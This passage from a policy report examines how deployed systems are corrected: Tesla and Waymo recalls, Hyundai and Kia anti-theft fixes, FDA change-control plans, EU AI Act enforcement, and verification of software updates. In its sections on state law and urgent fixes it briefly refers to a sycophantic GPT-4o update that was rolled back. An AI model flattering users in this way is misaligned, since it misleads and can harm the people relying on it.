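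That test is stronger evidence against the remedy than the number of crashes. In roughly the last year of its earlier analysis, NHTSA had found 216 crashes of these three types, or about 17 a month, compared with 20 in the later four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later figure was preliminary and covered only cars that had received the update, which many had not at first. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash. Its cars report mainly those in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

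NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles cars with and without the remedy had driven on Autopilot each week. Those figures would let the agency compare crash rates instead of counts. It also asked how many cars had the one-pull option switched on.

Tesla complicated the comparison by releasing other Autopilot updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. If such crashes became rarer, it would be hard to tell which update caused the drop. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not included these updates in the recall, which would have required the company to report on their progress.

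NHTSA has published no closing report, so the inquiry appears to be still open more than two and a half years later. NHTSA closed a separate investigation in April 2026, after Tesla had sent out several software updates, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. That investigation covered a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. The incidents NHTSA examined were rare, happened at low speed and injured nobody, but the agency said that closing the case did not mean the feature had no defect.

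### What owning the fleet changes

Tesla updated 98.8% of its cars, so the effect of its recall depends almost entirely on efficacy, the share of crashes the remedy prevents on updated cars. Multiplying coverage by efficacy shows that a remedy that prevented half of these crashes on updated cars would cut the total by about 49%, and one that prevented a tenth would cut it by about 10%. Updating the remaining 23,728 cars would hardly change either result. Waymo updated all its cars within 12 days of starting its school-bus update, but it still had to explain why violations continued.

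Owning its cars helped Waymo more with finding faults than with repairing them. Waymo knows which software each car is running, and its own monitoring picked up the first school-bus case, which had not led to a citation. Tesla may not learn of a crash if the car has no mobile signal or if the crash damages the car's antenna.

Waymo can also remove an ability more easily because it owns its cars. When it stops driving on freeways, passengers may face longer trips, but they don't lose a feature of a car they own. In its filing, Tesla describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways unless the driver is also using a separate city-streets feature. Tesla could have used the update to block Autosteer elsewhere. It chose stricter checks on driver attention instead, which let customers keep the feature but left them with more of the risk.

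## Hyundai and Kia: a software fix and a metal part against the same theft

Thieves in the United States began stealing Hyundais and Kias in large numbers in 2021. These cars are not AI systems, but they are a useful comparison with the Tesla and Waymo recalls because Hyundai and Kia tried both a software update and a metal part against one method of theft, and insurance researchers measured the update's effect. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than the others. But owners had to take their cars to a dealer to get the update, and after 22 months only about two in five eligible cars had it.

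### The missing immobilisers

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless a chip in the key sends the right code. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* reports that immobilisers were standard on 96% of other manufacturers' 2015 models but only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models. Both companies sold some cars without them until the 2022 model year. Thieves found they could break into these cars, remove the ignition cylinder (the part the key turns) and start the engine without a key.

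The thefts rose fast once the method spread. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, thieves took 384 Hyundais and Kias in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The same source links the stolen cars to five homicides, 36 robberies and 265 traffic accidents in Minneapolis in 2022.

In Los Angeles, the thefts came before the trend usually blamed for them, in which teenagers calling themselves the "Kia Boys" spread the method through online videos. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a study of police records, led by P. Jeffrey Brantingham of UCLA, which found that thefts of the Hyundai Sonata began climbing sharply in February 2021, more than a year before the trend became widely known. Rising thefts predicted later Google searches for "Kia Boys",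 but the searches did not predict thefts. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026) dates the start of the rise in Los Angeles to 2020. If thieves learned about the weakness mostly from one another, removing the videos would not have stopped them.

### Two fixes, both fitted by dealers

Hyundai made immobilisers standard on every car it built from November 2021, but this did not protect the millions of cars already sold. Hyundai and Kia began offering owners of those cars a free software update in February 2023, 14 months after the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, first reported the rise in theft claims. Hyundai released the software for different models in four batches between 13 February and 13 April, according to its dealer guide, *Campaign 993 Anti-Theft Immobilizer Software* (2024).

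The update changes the software in the computer that controls the car's alarm and locks. When the driver locks the doors with the key fob, the car sets its alarm and blocks the ignition. The ignition stays blocked after the alarm stops sounding. The driver normally lifts the block by unlocking the car with the fob, though on some models unlocking the driver's door with the key also works.

The update therefore protects a car only if the driver locks it with the key fob. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) notes that many people habitually use the switch on the door instead, which doesn't activate the block. In May 2024, 15 months after the launch, Hyundai revised its dealer guide to place more emphasis on the fob.

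Roughly 20% of the affected cars could not take the software, in some cases because they had no factory alarm for it to build on. The companies offered their owners a zinc-reinforced sleeve that fits around the ignition cylinder and stops thieves from removing it. Hyundai also gave these owners steering-wheel locks.

| | Software update | Zinc sleeve |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Blocks the ignition while the alarm is set | Shields the ignition cylinder |
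| What the driver must do | Lock the car with the fob | Nothing |
| Work at the dealer (Hyundai) | About 20 minutes | Less than an hour |
| First offered to | Cars whose systems could run it | The roughly 20% that could not |
| Published effect on theft claims | 46% fewer | None |

The software could interfere with alarms and remote starters that owners had bought separately, so Hyundai let those owners decline it. Some 2018 Elantras needed a revised version, and Hyundai offered their owners an incentive to come back for it.

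### Measuring the update

The companies gave the Highway Loss Data Institute the identification numbers of the eligible cars and told it which ones had received the update. The institute's analysts matched these numbers to insurance records. Its report, *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), covers claims from 2023 and 2024.

The analysts used a Poisson regression, a standard method for modeling counts of fairly rare events, to estimate how much each factor multiplies the expected number of claims. They controlled for the car's model and year, the state where its owner kept it, the density of vehicles there, the driver's age, sex and marital status, the type of insurance, and the month. In effect, the regression compares updated and non-updated cars that are alike in all these ways.

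For Hyundai, the update's coefficient in the regression is −0.6175. Since e^−0.6175 is about 0.54, updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than comparable cars without the update. The margin of sampling error is about one percentage point either way, because the study covers so many cars. For Kia, the reduction was 45%.

The first estimate, in the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2024), had been higher.

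| Updated cars compared with the others | May 2024 estimate (claims in 2023) | May 2025 estimate (claims in 2023 and 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All theft claims | 53% fewer | 46% fewer |
| Whole-vehicle thefts | 64% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Vandalism claims | 61% more | 50% more |

"All theft claims" includes thefts of parts and belongings, which an ignition block cannot prevent. This helps explain why the update had a larger effect on whole-vehicle thefts. Most insurers don't report which kind of theft occurred, so the analysts counted a claim as a whole-vehicle theft if the payment was close to the car's value. A car that thieves took for a joyride and left with minor damage would probably not meet that test.

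The estimates fell because thefts of cars without the update dropped especially quickly in the second half of 2024, narrowing the gap between them and updated cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that thieves were losing interest in Hyundais and Kias in general. The gap could also narrow if thieves were learning to get past the update, but claims for updated cars were falling too, which makes a large rise in successful bypasses unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

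### Broken windows instead of stolen cars

The increase in vandalism probably comes from failed thefts, in which a thief breaks a window and damages the steering column before finding that the car won't start. The owner is still left with a repair bill.

Suppose cars without the update have 12 theft claims and 9 vandalism claims per 1,000 cars each year, close to the average for all Hyundais and Kias in late 2023. With 46% fewer thefts and 50% more vandalism, updated cars would have 6.5 theft claims and 13.5 vandalism claims. The total would fall only from 21 to 20. Owners would still be much better off, because vandalism costs far less than the loss of a car, and thieves can't hit anyone with a car they can't start.

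The vandalism figures are also evidence about displacement. Dealers put stickers on the windows of updated cars, so thieves could have picked out the cars without the update, as in the example of the delivery robots. If most thieves had done so, updated cars should have had fewer broken windows. Vandalism rose instead, which suggests that many thieves did not notice or believe the stickers. Some may still have moved on to another Hyundai after failing to start the first. If so, the 46% overstates the number of thefts prevented.

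### How many cars had the update

By December 2024, 41% of the eligible Hyundais and 40% of the eligible Kias in the insurance database had received the update. Tesla's Autopilot remedy, sent over the network, reached 90% of cars in under four months. Hyundai's letters told some owners that their cars had no safety defect. The company ran its update as a service campaign, so it did not have to publish the quarterly progress reports that a recall requires.

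The 41% figure probably understates the share of cars in use that have the update. The list of eligible cars includes some that owners had scrapped or insurers had written off, so a car that left the road in 2023 without the update still counts as not updated. When the analysts looked only at cars with an insurance record in December 2024, the share of Hyundais with the update ranged from 42% in Wyoming to 73% in the states with the highest rates. The national share among those cars must therefore also have been above 41%.

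The companies' own figures are even higher. Hyundai and Kia reported that about 60% of eligible cars had the update by July 2024, and Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia’s Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) quotes Hyundai as saying its share was 68% the following March. Hyundai may have excluded scrapped cars, but the article doesn't explain how the company calculated the number. The insurance data leave out cars that aren't insured against theft.

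### A predicted fall of 19% and an actual fall of 71%

Multiplying coverage by efficacy gives the fall in thefts that the update should have caused. For Hyundai, that is 0.41 × 0.46, or about 19%. At the peak in mid-2023, the eligible Hyundais had about 37 theft claims a year for every 1,000 insured cars. A 19% fall would have lowered the rate to about 30. By December 2024 it had fallen 71%, to nearly 11.

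A higher coverage figure can't close this gap. With Hyundai's own figure of 68%, the formula gives a fall of 31%, and it would give only 46% even if every car had the update. The 19% is also somewhat too high, because some owners had already installed the update before the peak.

Most of the fall must therefore have come from something that also reduced thefts of cars without the update. The regression supports this. Its monthly estimates, which hold update status constant, imply that the claim rate for a given Hyundai fell by 62% between July 2023 and December 2024. Combining that with the 19% leaves 31% of the original rate (0.38 × 0.81), a fall of 69%, which is very close to the actual fall.

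The general decline in car theft accounts for a small part of the 62%. Thefts of all makes in the United States fell 16.6% in 2024, and Claims Journal cites experts who credit better supplies of parts and new cars, weaker black markets and police action against theft rings. But that figure includes Hyundais and Kias. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that they made up 21% of thefts in 2023 and 16% in 2024, so thefts of all other makes fell by only about 11%.

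The trend of stealing these cars may also have faded. Thefts measured from the peak of a trend will show a large fall afterwards, whatever the manufacturer does. Some of the cars at greatest risk had left the insurance data by then, because thieves had wrecked them or their owners could no longer get insurance.

The update may have deterred thieves from trying to steal any of these cars, updated or not, which is a more favourable explanation for the companies. The Highway Loss Data Institute thinks this is likely. If so, the update prevented more thefts than the formula suggests. Vandalism fell in both groups during 2024, which suggests that thieves were making fewer attempts, but a fading craze would also have reduced attempts. If the update was deterring thieves, thefts of cars without it should have fallen faster in states where more owners had installed it. The study does not report that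 comparison.

Hyundai and Kia thefts remained common even where update rates were high. Minnesota had one of the highest update rates for Hyundais, but the two makes accounted for 22% of stolen vehicles in Saint Paul in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2020. Nationally, IIHS's *Camaro ZL1 tops chart of most-stolen vehicles* (2025) reports a December 2024 rate of under two claims per 1,000 for cars of all makes from the same years, less than a fifth of the rate for Hyundais eligible for the update.

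### Owners who sought the update

To get the update, owners had to learn about it, book an appointment and drive to a dealer. People who do that may also be more likely to park in a garage or use a steering-wheel lock. The regression controls for the driver's age and the state but not for these habits, so some of the 46% may be due to them rather than to the update.

A theft can also prompt an owner to get the update. If thieves took a car in May and the owner recovered it and had it updated in June, the claim counts toward the total for cars without the update. This would make the update look more effective than it was.

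Other differences would instead make the software look less effective than it is. The District of Columbia had the highest update rate for Kias and one of the highest for Hyundais, and in the regression its rate of Hyundai theft claims was about nine times that of Texas. Owners whose neighbours' cars are stolen have more reason to visit a dealer for the update. The study adjusts for differences between states but not between neighbourhoods, so the updated cars may have faced a higher risk of theft than the cars it compares them with. It also counts cars as unprotected if their owners declined the software because they had bought their own alarms.

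The increase in vandalism is evidence that careful owners don't explain the whole result. If updated cars had mostly been in safe garages, thieves should have broken fewer of their windows, not 50% more. The update probably prevented a substantial share of thefts, but the exact share is much less certain than the narrow margin of sampling error suggests.

### The settlement

On 16 December 2025, Hyundai and Kia settled an investigation by the attorneys general of 34 states and the District of Columbia. They agreed to offer the sleeve free to owners of all affected cars, including those who already had the software, and to fit immobilisers or equivalent technology in all future cars for the US market. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the new offer covers nearly 4 million Hyundais and about 3.1 million Kias.

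The states alleged that thieves could bypass the software and often did. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Multistate Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) calls it "easily bypassed". The companies denied the allegations and any wrongdoing. In the settlement, the Vermont Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2025), they maintain that the software addresses the theft method popularised on social media. The dispute ended without a trial, so no court ruled on the allegations.

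The insurance study can't settle the dispute either, because different causes could produce the same drop in thefts. If the software stopped 90% of thefts whenever it was on, and drivers remembered to lock with the fob half the time, thefts would fall by 45%. They would also fall by 45% if every driver used the fob and thieves got past the block in 55% of their attempts. The companies could blame drivers' habits in the first case, while the second would support the states. Matt Moore of the Highway Loss Data Institute called the software "extremely effective" in 2024, and in August 2025 he still recommended it as the best way to protect these cars. It could have been the best fix then available to most owners even if thieves sometimes defeated it.

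People whose cars had the software, or who had an appointment to get it, can claim compensation for thefts and attempted thefts since 29 April 2025. The maximum payment is $4,500, for a total loss. The companies together will pay no more than $4.5 million for these claims, enough for 1,000 payments of that size.

### The sleeve in 2026

The sleeve works however the driver locks the car, so it doesn't depend on the fob as the software does. But it is more expensive. The companies estimated that fitting it to every eligible car could cost more than $500 million, or about $70 a car.

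As of early December 2026, neither the companies nor the states appear to have published the number of owners who have had the sleeve fitted or any measurement of its effect on theft. The settlement requires the companies to send nine of the states monthly installation figures for both fixes, monitor police reports, and alert the affected states if thefts of cars with either fix rise significantly. This information could eventually show how many owners have had the sleeve fitted and whether it reduces theft, but the companies do not have to publish it under the settlement.

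FI Showroom's *Fewer Cars Disappeared Last Year* (2026) reports nearly 660,000 vehicle thefts nationwide in 2025, the lowest number in decades, and the Hyundai and Kia share fell again, to 14%. The wider offer of the sleeve cannot explain that fall, because notices to the other 80% of owners were due only in early 2026.

The sleeve's added benefit will depend partly on who gets it. Suppose it cuts thefts by 80% and a fifth of owners have it fitted. If none of those owners had the software, total thefts would fall by 16% of the level without any fix. If all of them already had it, and it had prevented 46% of thefts of their cars, the sleeve would reduce total thefts by only about 9% of that level. The second case may be closer to reality, because owners who responded to the manufacturer's first letter are probably more likely to respond to another.

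Owners have until 31 March 2027 to request a free sleeve. Kia America originally gave owners whose cars could not take the software until 1 July 2025, according to its letter to them, *REMINDER*. After the free period, the companies only have to consider selling the sleeve at a reasonable price while supplies last.

The cars will be on the road much longer than that. Brantingham's team looked at older Honda Civics and Toyota Camrys, which remained attractive to thieves for 20 to 30 years after the manufacturers added immobilisers to new ones. On that basis, the team expects thefts of the vulnerable Sonatas in Los Angeles to stay above normal until about 2042. Walford reports that the researchers expect the risk to shift towards poorer neighbourhoods as the cars change hands. Many people who will own these cars in the 2030s don't own them yet, so they won't have received the letters offering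 a free sleeve.

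## Legal rules for changing systems already in use

Laws on systems already in use differ mainly on when a company must get a change approved and when an authority can order one. Requiring approval can stop a harmful update, and an order can force a correction the company doesn't want to make. Hyundai and Kia did not need approval to release their anti-theft software, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles. A company may need permission before it updates a medical AI device or a car sold in Europe. The approval rules mostly do not apply to general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI did not need permission for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the EU's AI Act would not require it today.

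### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a later change therefore generally requires another submission. This approach suits a metal implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every year.

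A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

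- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the software, test each new version and deliver it to users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and sets out how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The protocol commits the manufacturer to a test before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder to choose a more favorable test later. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications require a new submission even with a plan, and the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when one is needed.

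### Fibresolve, from version 1 to version 2

Fibresolve is a program that examines chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors use it before deciding on invasive tests such as a lung biopsy. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan, and its maker, IMVARIA, has since developed a second version under that plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the process and lists IMVARIA among its author affiliations.

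The plan specified which types of change the company could make. Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air someone can breathe out. The final answer combines both models. For patients with no breathing test on record, the program uses version 1. Missing tests are the sort of risk an impact assessment should anticipate.

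Under the protocol, the company had to keep the patients it used for testing separate from those it used for training. Version 2 then had to meet the same targets as version 1, identifying more than 30% of IPF patients (sensitivity) and correctly ruling out more than 80% of other patients (specificity). The company also had to show that neither measure was 10 or more percentage points lower than in version 1. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

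| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly ruled out, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed on only 10 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. With so few disagreements, the improvement in sensitivity could be due to chance, but a large decline is unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 1.2-point decline to a 9.1-point improvement.

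An update slightly worse than the original could also pass under the 10-point margin. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, several small declines could add up to a large one. IMVARIA prevented this by comparing every update with the version the FDA authorised.

Reusing the same patients makes the comparison fair, but a company that tests many candidate versions on one group may choose the version that happens to suit that group. These patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so they provide little evidence of how well either version works with newer scanners. The update also didn't help with the hardest cases, patients with IPF whose lungs still worked well. Both versions detected IPF in only 11.8% of them.

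### Why few manufacturers have a plan

Most AI devices do not have these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The 2025 share was 10.2%, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that cites the consultancy Innolitics. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) counted 295 clearances, so about 30 devices had a plan. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 count covers only the most common route to market.

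*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis called the low use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. A surgeons' society similarly warns in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without good plans, regulatory review could delay improvements that would benefit patients.

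The numbers are probably low partly because a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before selling the device. IMVARIA could foresee that clinical measurements might improve its program, but a company can't describe the repair for a fault nobody has discovered. A plan is therefore much more useful for routine improvements than for emergencies.

### Substantial modification in the EU

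The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade students or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. This resembles the American plan, but the FDA itself reviews a manufacturer's plan, while in the EU, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess their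 own products. These providers can therefore both write and approve the list of permitted changes.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows that the definition can be hard to apply. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported the series or contributed to it. In one example, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer only lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

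Changes made for safety may also require a new assessment. CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes reconfiguring filters and moving safety thresholds, without distinguishing between tightening and loosening a filter. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may require a new assessment, although a company may need a new operating system to stay secure.

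An update can also cause harm without being substantial. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first program's maker recalibrates it on data from newer patients, as its plan allows, which makes its estimates more accurate. But the alarm program was designed around the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither company has broken the rule, and nobody has to reassess the two programs together.

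CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples of changes that do and do not count. The Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. Until the guidelines appear, a provider has good reason to describe future changes as broadly as it can in the first assessment, because any change it leaves out may require another assessment.

The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged. A company that significantly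 redesigned its hiring software to make it safer, for example, would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

### Vehicle software under UN and Chinese rules

Carmakers in the EU, Japan and many other places need government approval for each type of vehicle before they sell it. An over-the-air update could change a car so that its approval no longer covers it. UN Regulation 156, from 2020, deals with this problem. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

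The regulation requires each manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for testing, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority or its technical service audits the system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the owner what an update is for and prevent driving during installation if it would be dangerous.

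For each update, the manufacturer decides whether it affects anything that the authorities approved. A new music player would not, so the manufacturer can send it out. A change to how the car keeps its lane could affect the steering approval, which falls under UN Regulation 79, so the manufacturer has to ask the authority to extend the approval before releasing it. The manufacturer also gives the steering software a new identification number, called an RXSWIN, where the X stands for the regulation. Inspectors can read this number from the car and compare it with the approved one.

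The number identifies the approved software but does not measure how well it drives. The system also relies on the manufacturer to judge which updates matter. Auditors examine the procedure for making that judgement, but they do not test every update the manufacturer considers minor.

China's national standard GB 44496-2024 sets similar technical requirements and has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Chinese regulators also worry that carmakers will use updates to hide defects. If a company repairs dangerous brakes without telling anyone, owners may never learn that their cars were unsafe, and the authorities can't investigate whether the repair works or whether the fault has already injured anyone. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator tightened their supervision of updates. Companies must file updates with the authorities before sending them out,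 and must treat any update that removes a safety defect as a recall.

US recall law also requires a company to report a safety defect that it fixes with a software update, but the company can install the fix before reporting the defect, as Waymo did with its school-bus software.

### Orders under the EU AI Act

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system on its own initiative. This duty begins on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

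National authorities have had powers to intervene since 2 August 2026. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, an authority that suspects an AI system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it, but the article sets no time limit for the evaluation. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system.

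*Article 82* allows an authority to demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This lets authorities address faults that lawmakers and standards bodies did not foresee.

The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms, such as Grok on X. It can order a company to comply within a set period, or to withdraw or recall the system. If the company ignores the order, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could face penalties of up to €5 million for each day of delay. The AI Office must publish its decisions, so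 outsiders will learn at least the main points of what it ordered.

The European Commission has a separate power over the general-purpose models themselves. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request measures to reduce a danger if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Cooley confirms that the Omnibus did not delay these enforcement powers, which also began on 2 August 2026.

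This gives the EU a much clearer legal basis for withdrawing a model than the US government had when it used an export-control letter against Fable 5. But a recall could not remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model either. The new ban on nudification tools therefore requires providers to correct reported misuse, but only through measures that are reasonable given how they released the system.

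In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the authorities can act quickly. They argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which poorly describes AI agents that adapt and use new tools. They also think that dividing the work between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention, and that governments lack the necessary experts and money. The Omnibus reduces some of the overlap by giving the AI Office sole control of many systems. But a national authority that sees a danger in one of those systems must ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

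### Duties after release in three US states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest AI developers mainly by requiring them to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report on that model. The rule for modified models resembles the EU's concept of substantial modification, but California does not require the developer to obtain an assessment or wait for an answer.

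SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Such incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. A sycophantic update like GPT-4o's probably would not qualify, even if it harmed some users.

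New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

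None of the three laws appears to let a state agency order a developer to change or withdraw a model. Officials could learn about a dangerous model from an incident report within days, but they would then have to persuade the developer to act, seek a penalty for breaking the disclosure rules or go to court under another law. Legal action under other laws can lead to changes, as it did with Hyundai and Kia, but their settlement came almost three years after the companies released their software, which would be far too long a delay for a dangerous AI model.

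### Urgent fixes

A strict approval rule can leave a dangerous fault in a deployed system while officials study the repair. Most of these regimes therefore make exceptions for urgent changes, though they differ on which changes qualify.

| Rules | What a company can do without prior review | What needs more |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Make changes in an authorised plan, and many fixes that only improve cybersecurity or restore the device to its cleared specification | Other significant changes need a new submission |
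| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Make repairs that affect neither compliance nor purpose | A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but a national authority can allow use in the meantime for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life |
| UN Regulation 156 | Send updates that do not affect approved features | Other updates need an extended approval, even if they are urgent |
| China, vehicles | Nothing, since even minor updates need a filing | Repairing a safety defect means carrying out a recall |
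| US, vehicles | Install any repair | The company must report a safety defect, and the regulator can question the repair later |

Waymo's school-bus fault illustrates how a required review could delay a repair. The company approved the repair on 30 October 2025 and had installed it on every car 18 days later. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of medical device submission within 90 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. If Waymo had needed a review of that length, its cars would have kept the faulty software until at least late January, unless the company had taken them off the road.

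But an earlier Waymo update had caused most or all of that fault. A review of the August release might have prevented the problem if the reviewers had tested how the cars behaved around stopped school buses. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's own tests would also have approved the GPT-4o update. Review is most valuable when the reviewer looks for something the company has not, so a change control plan that only repeats the company's usual tests would offer little protection against an unexpected fault.

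A company can also misuse the freedom to make quick repairs. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US government, the company admitted that employees had presented a later software update as an improvement to the cars. The update also made the software better at recognising the tests. A rule that exempted anything a company calls a repair from review would have allowed that update. Even a full review might have missed what the update did, because the company was deceiving regulators as well as customers.

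Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by treating restrictions differently from new behaviour. A regulator could let road restrictions like Waymo's, or a rollback like OpenAI's, take effect immediately and review only the permanent repair. Restrictions can also do harm. A hospital that loses a diagnostic program may miss diagnoses, and Fable 5's stricter filter blocked legitimate programmers. But a company can usually lift a mistaken restriction quickly.

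Allowing companies to make repairs before review works only if the regulator reviews them reasonably soon afterward. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo's school-bus repair almost a year after Waymo finished installing it, and has not yet published a result for the Tesla Autopilot inquiry it opened in April 2024.

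## How outsiders can check a change

A regulator reviewing a repair, or a customer relying on it, may want to know whether the company has installed it, whether it is the repair the company announced, and whether it reduces harm. Each question needs different evidence. Tesla's records showed that its Autopilot update had reached 98.8% of the recalled cars, but they couldn't show whether drivers with the update crashed less often.

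### Signed updates and version numbers

To sign an update, a manufacturer runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. The manufacturer then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Each device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and rejects any file whose signature fails this check.

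A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved exactly this file. Customers still have to trust the manufacturer to guard the key and to describe the file honestly. Volkswagen's update, which made its cars better at recognising emissions tests, could have carried a valid signature.

A signature doesn't prove that anyone installed the file, either. To check installation, an inspector needs a record from the device, such as the software number that UN rules require carmakers to make readable. But the car's software reports that number, so altered software could report the approved one. Remote attestation is harder to fake because protected hardware measures the software and signs the result. Nvidia's chips can also use it to prove their identity.

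### Public logs of released software

A transparency log is a public list of the hashes of every version a company has released. It is append-only, so the company can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without detection. A typical log has a fingerprint calculated from all its entries, so anyone who saved an earlier fingerprint can check that the old entries are still there. The company might still show different logs to different people, who would discover this only by comparing fingerprints.

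Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that uses such a log. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone:

1. Apple adds the hash of each production release to the log.
2. A server sends the user's phone an attestation of the release it is running.
3. The phone checks that this release is in the log.
4. If it is, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise, it sends them nothing.

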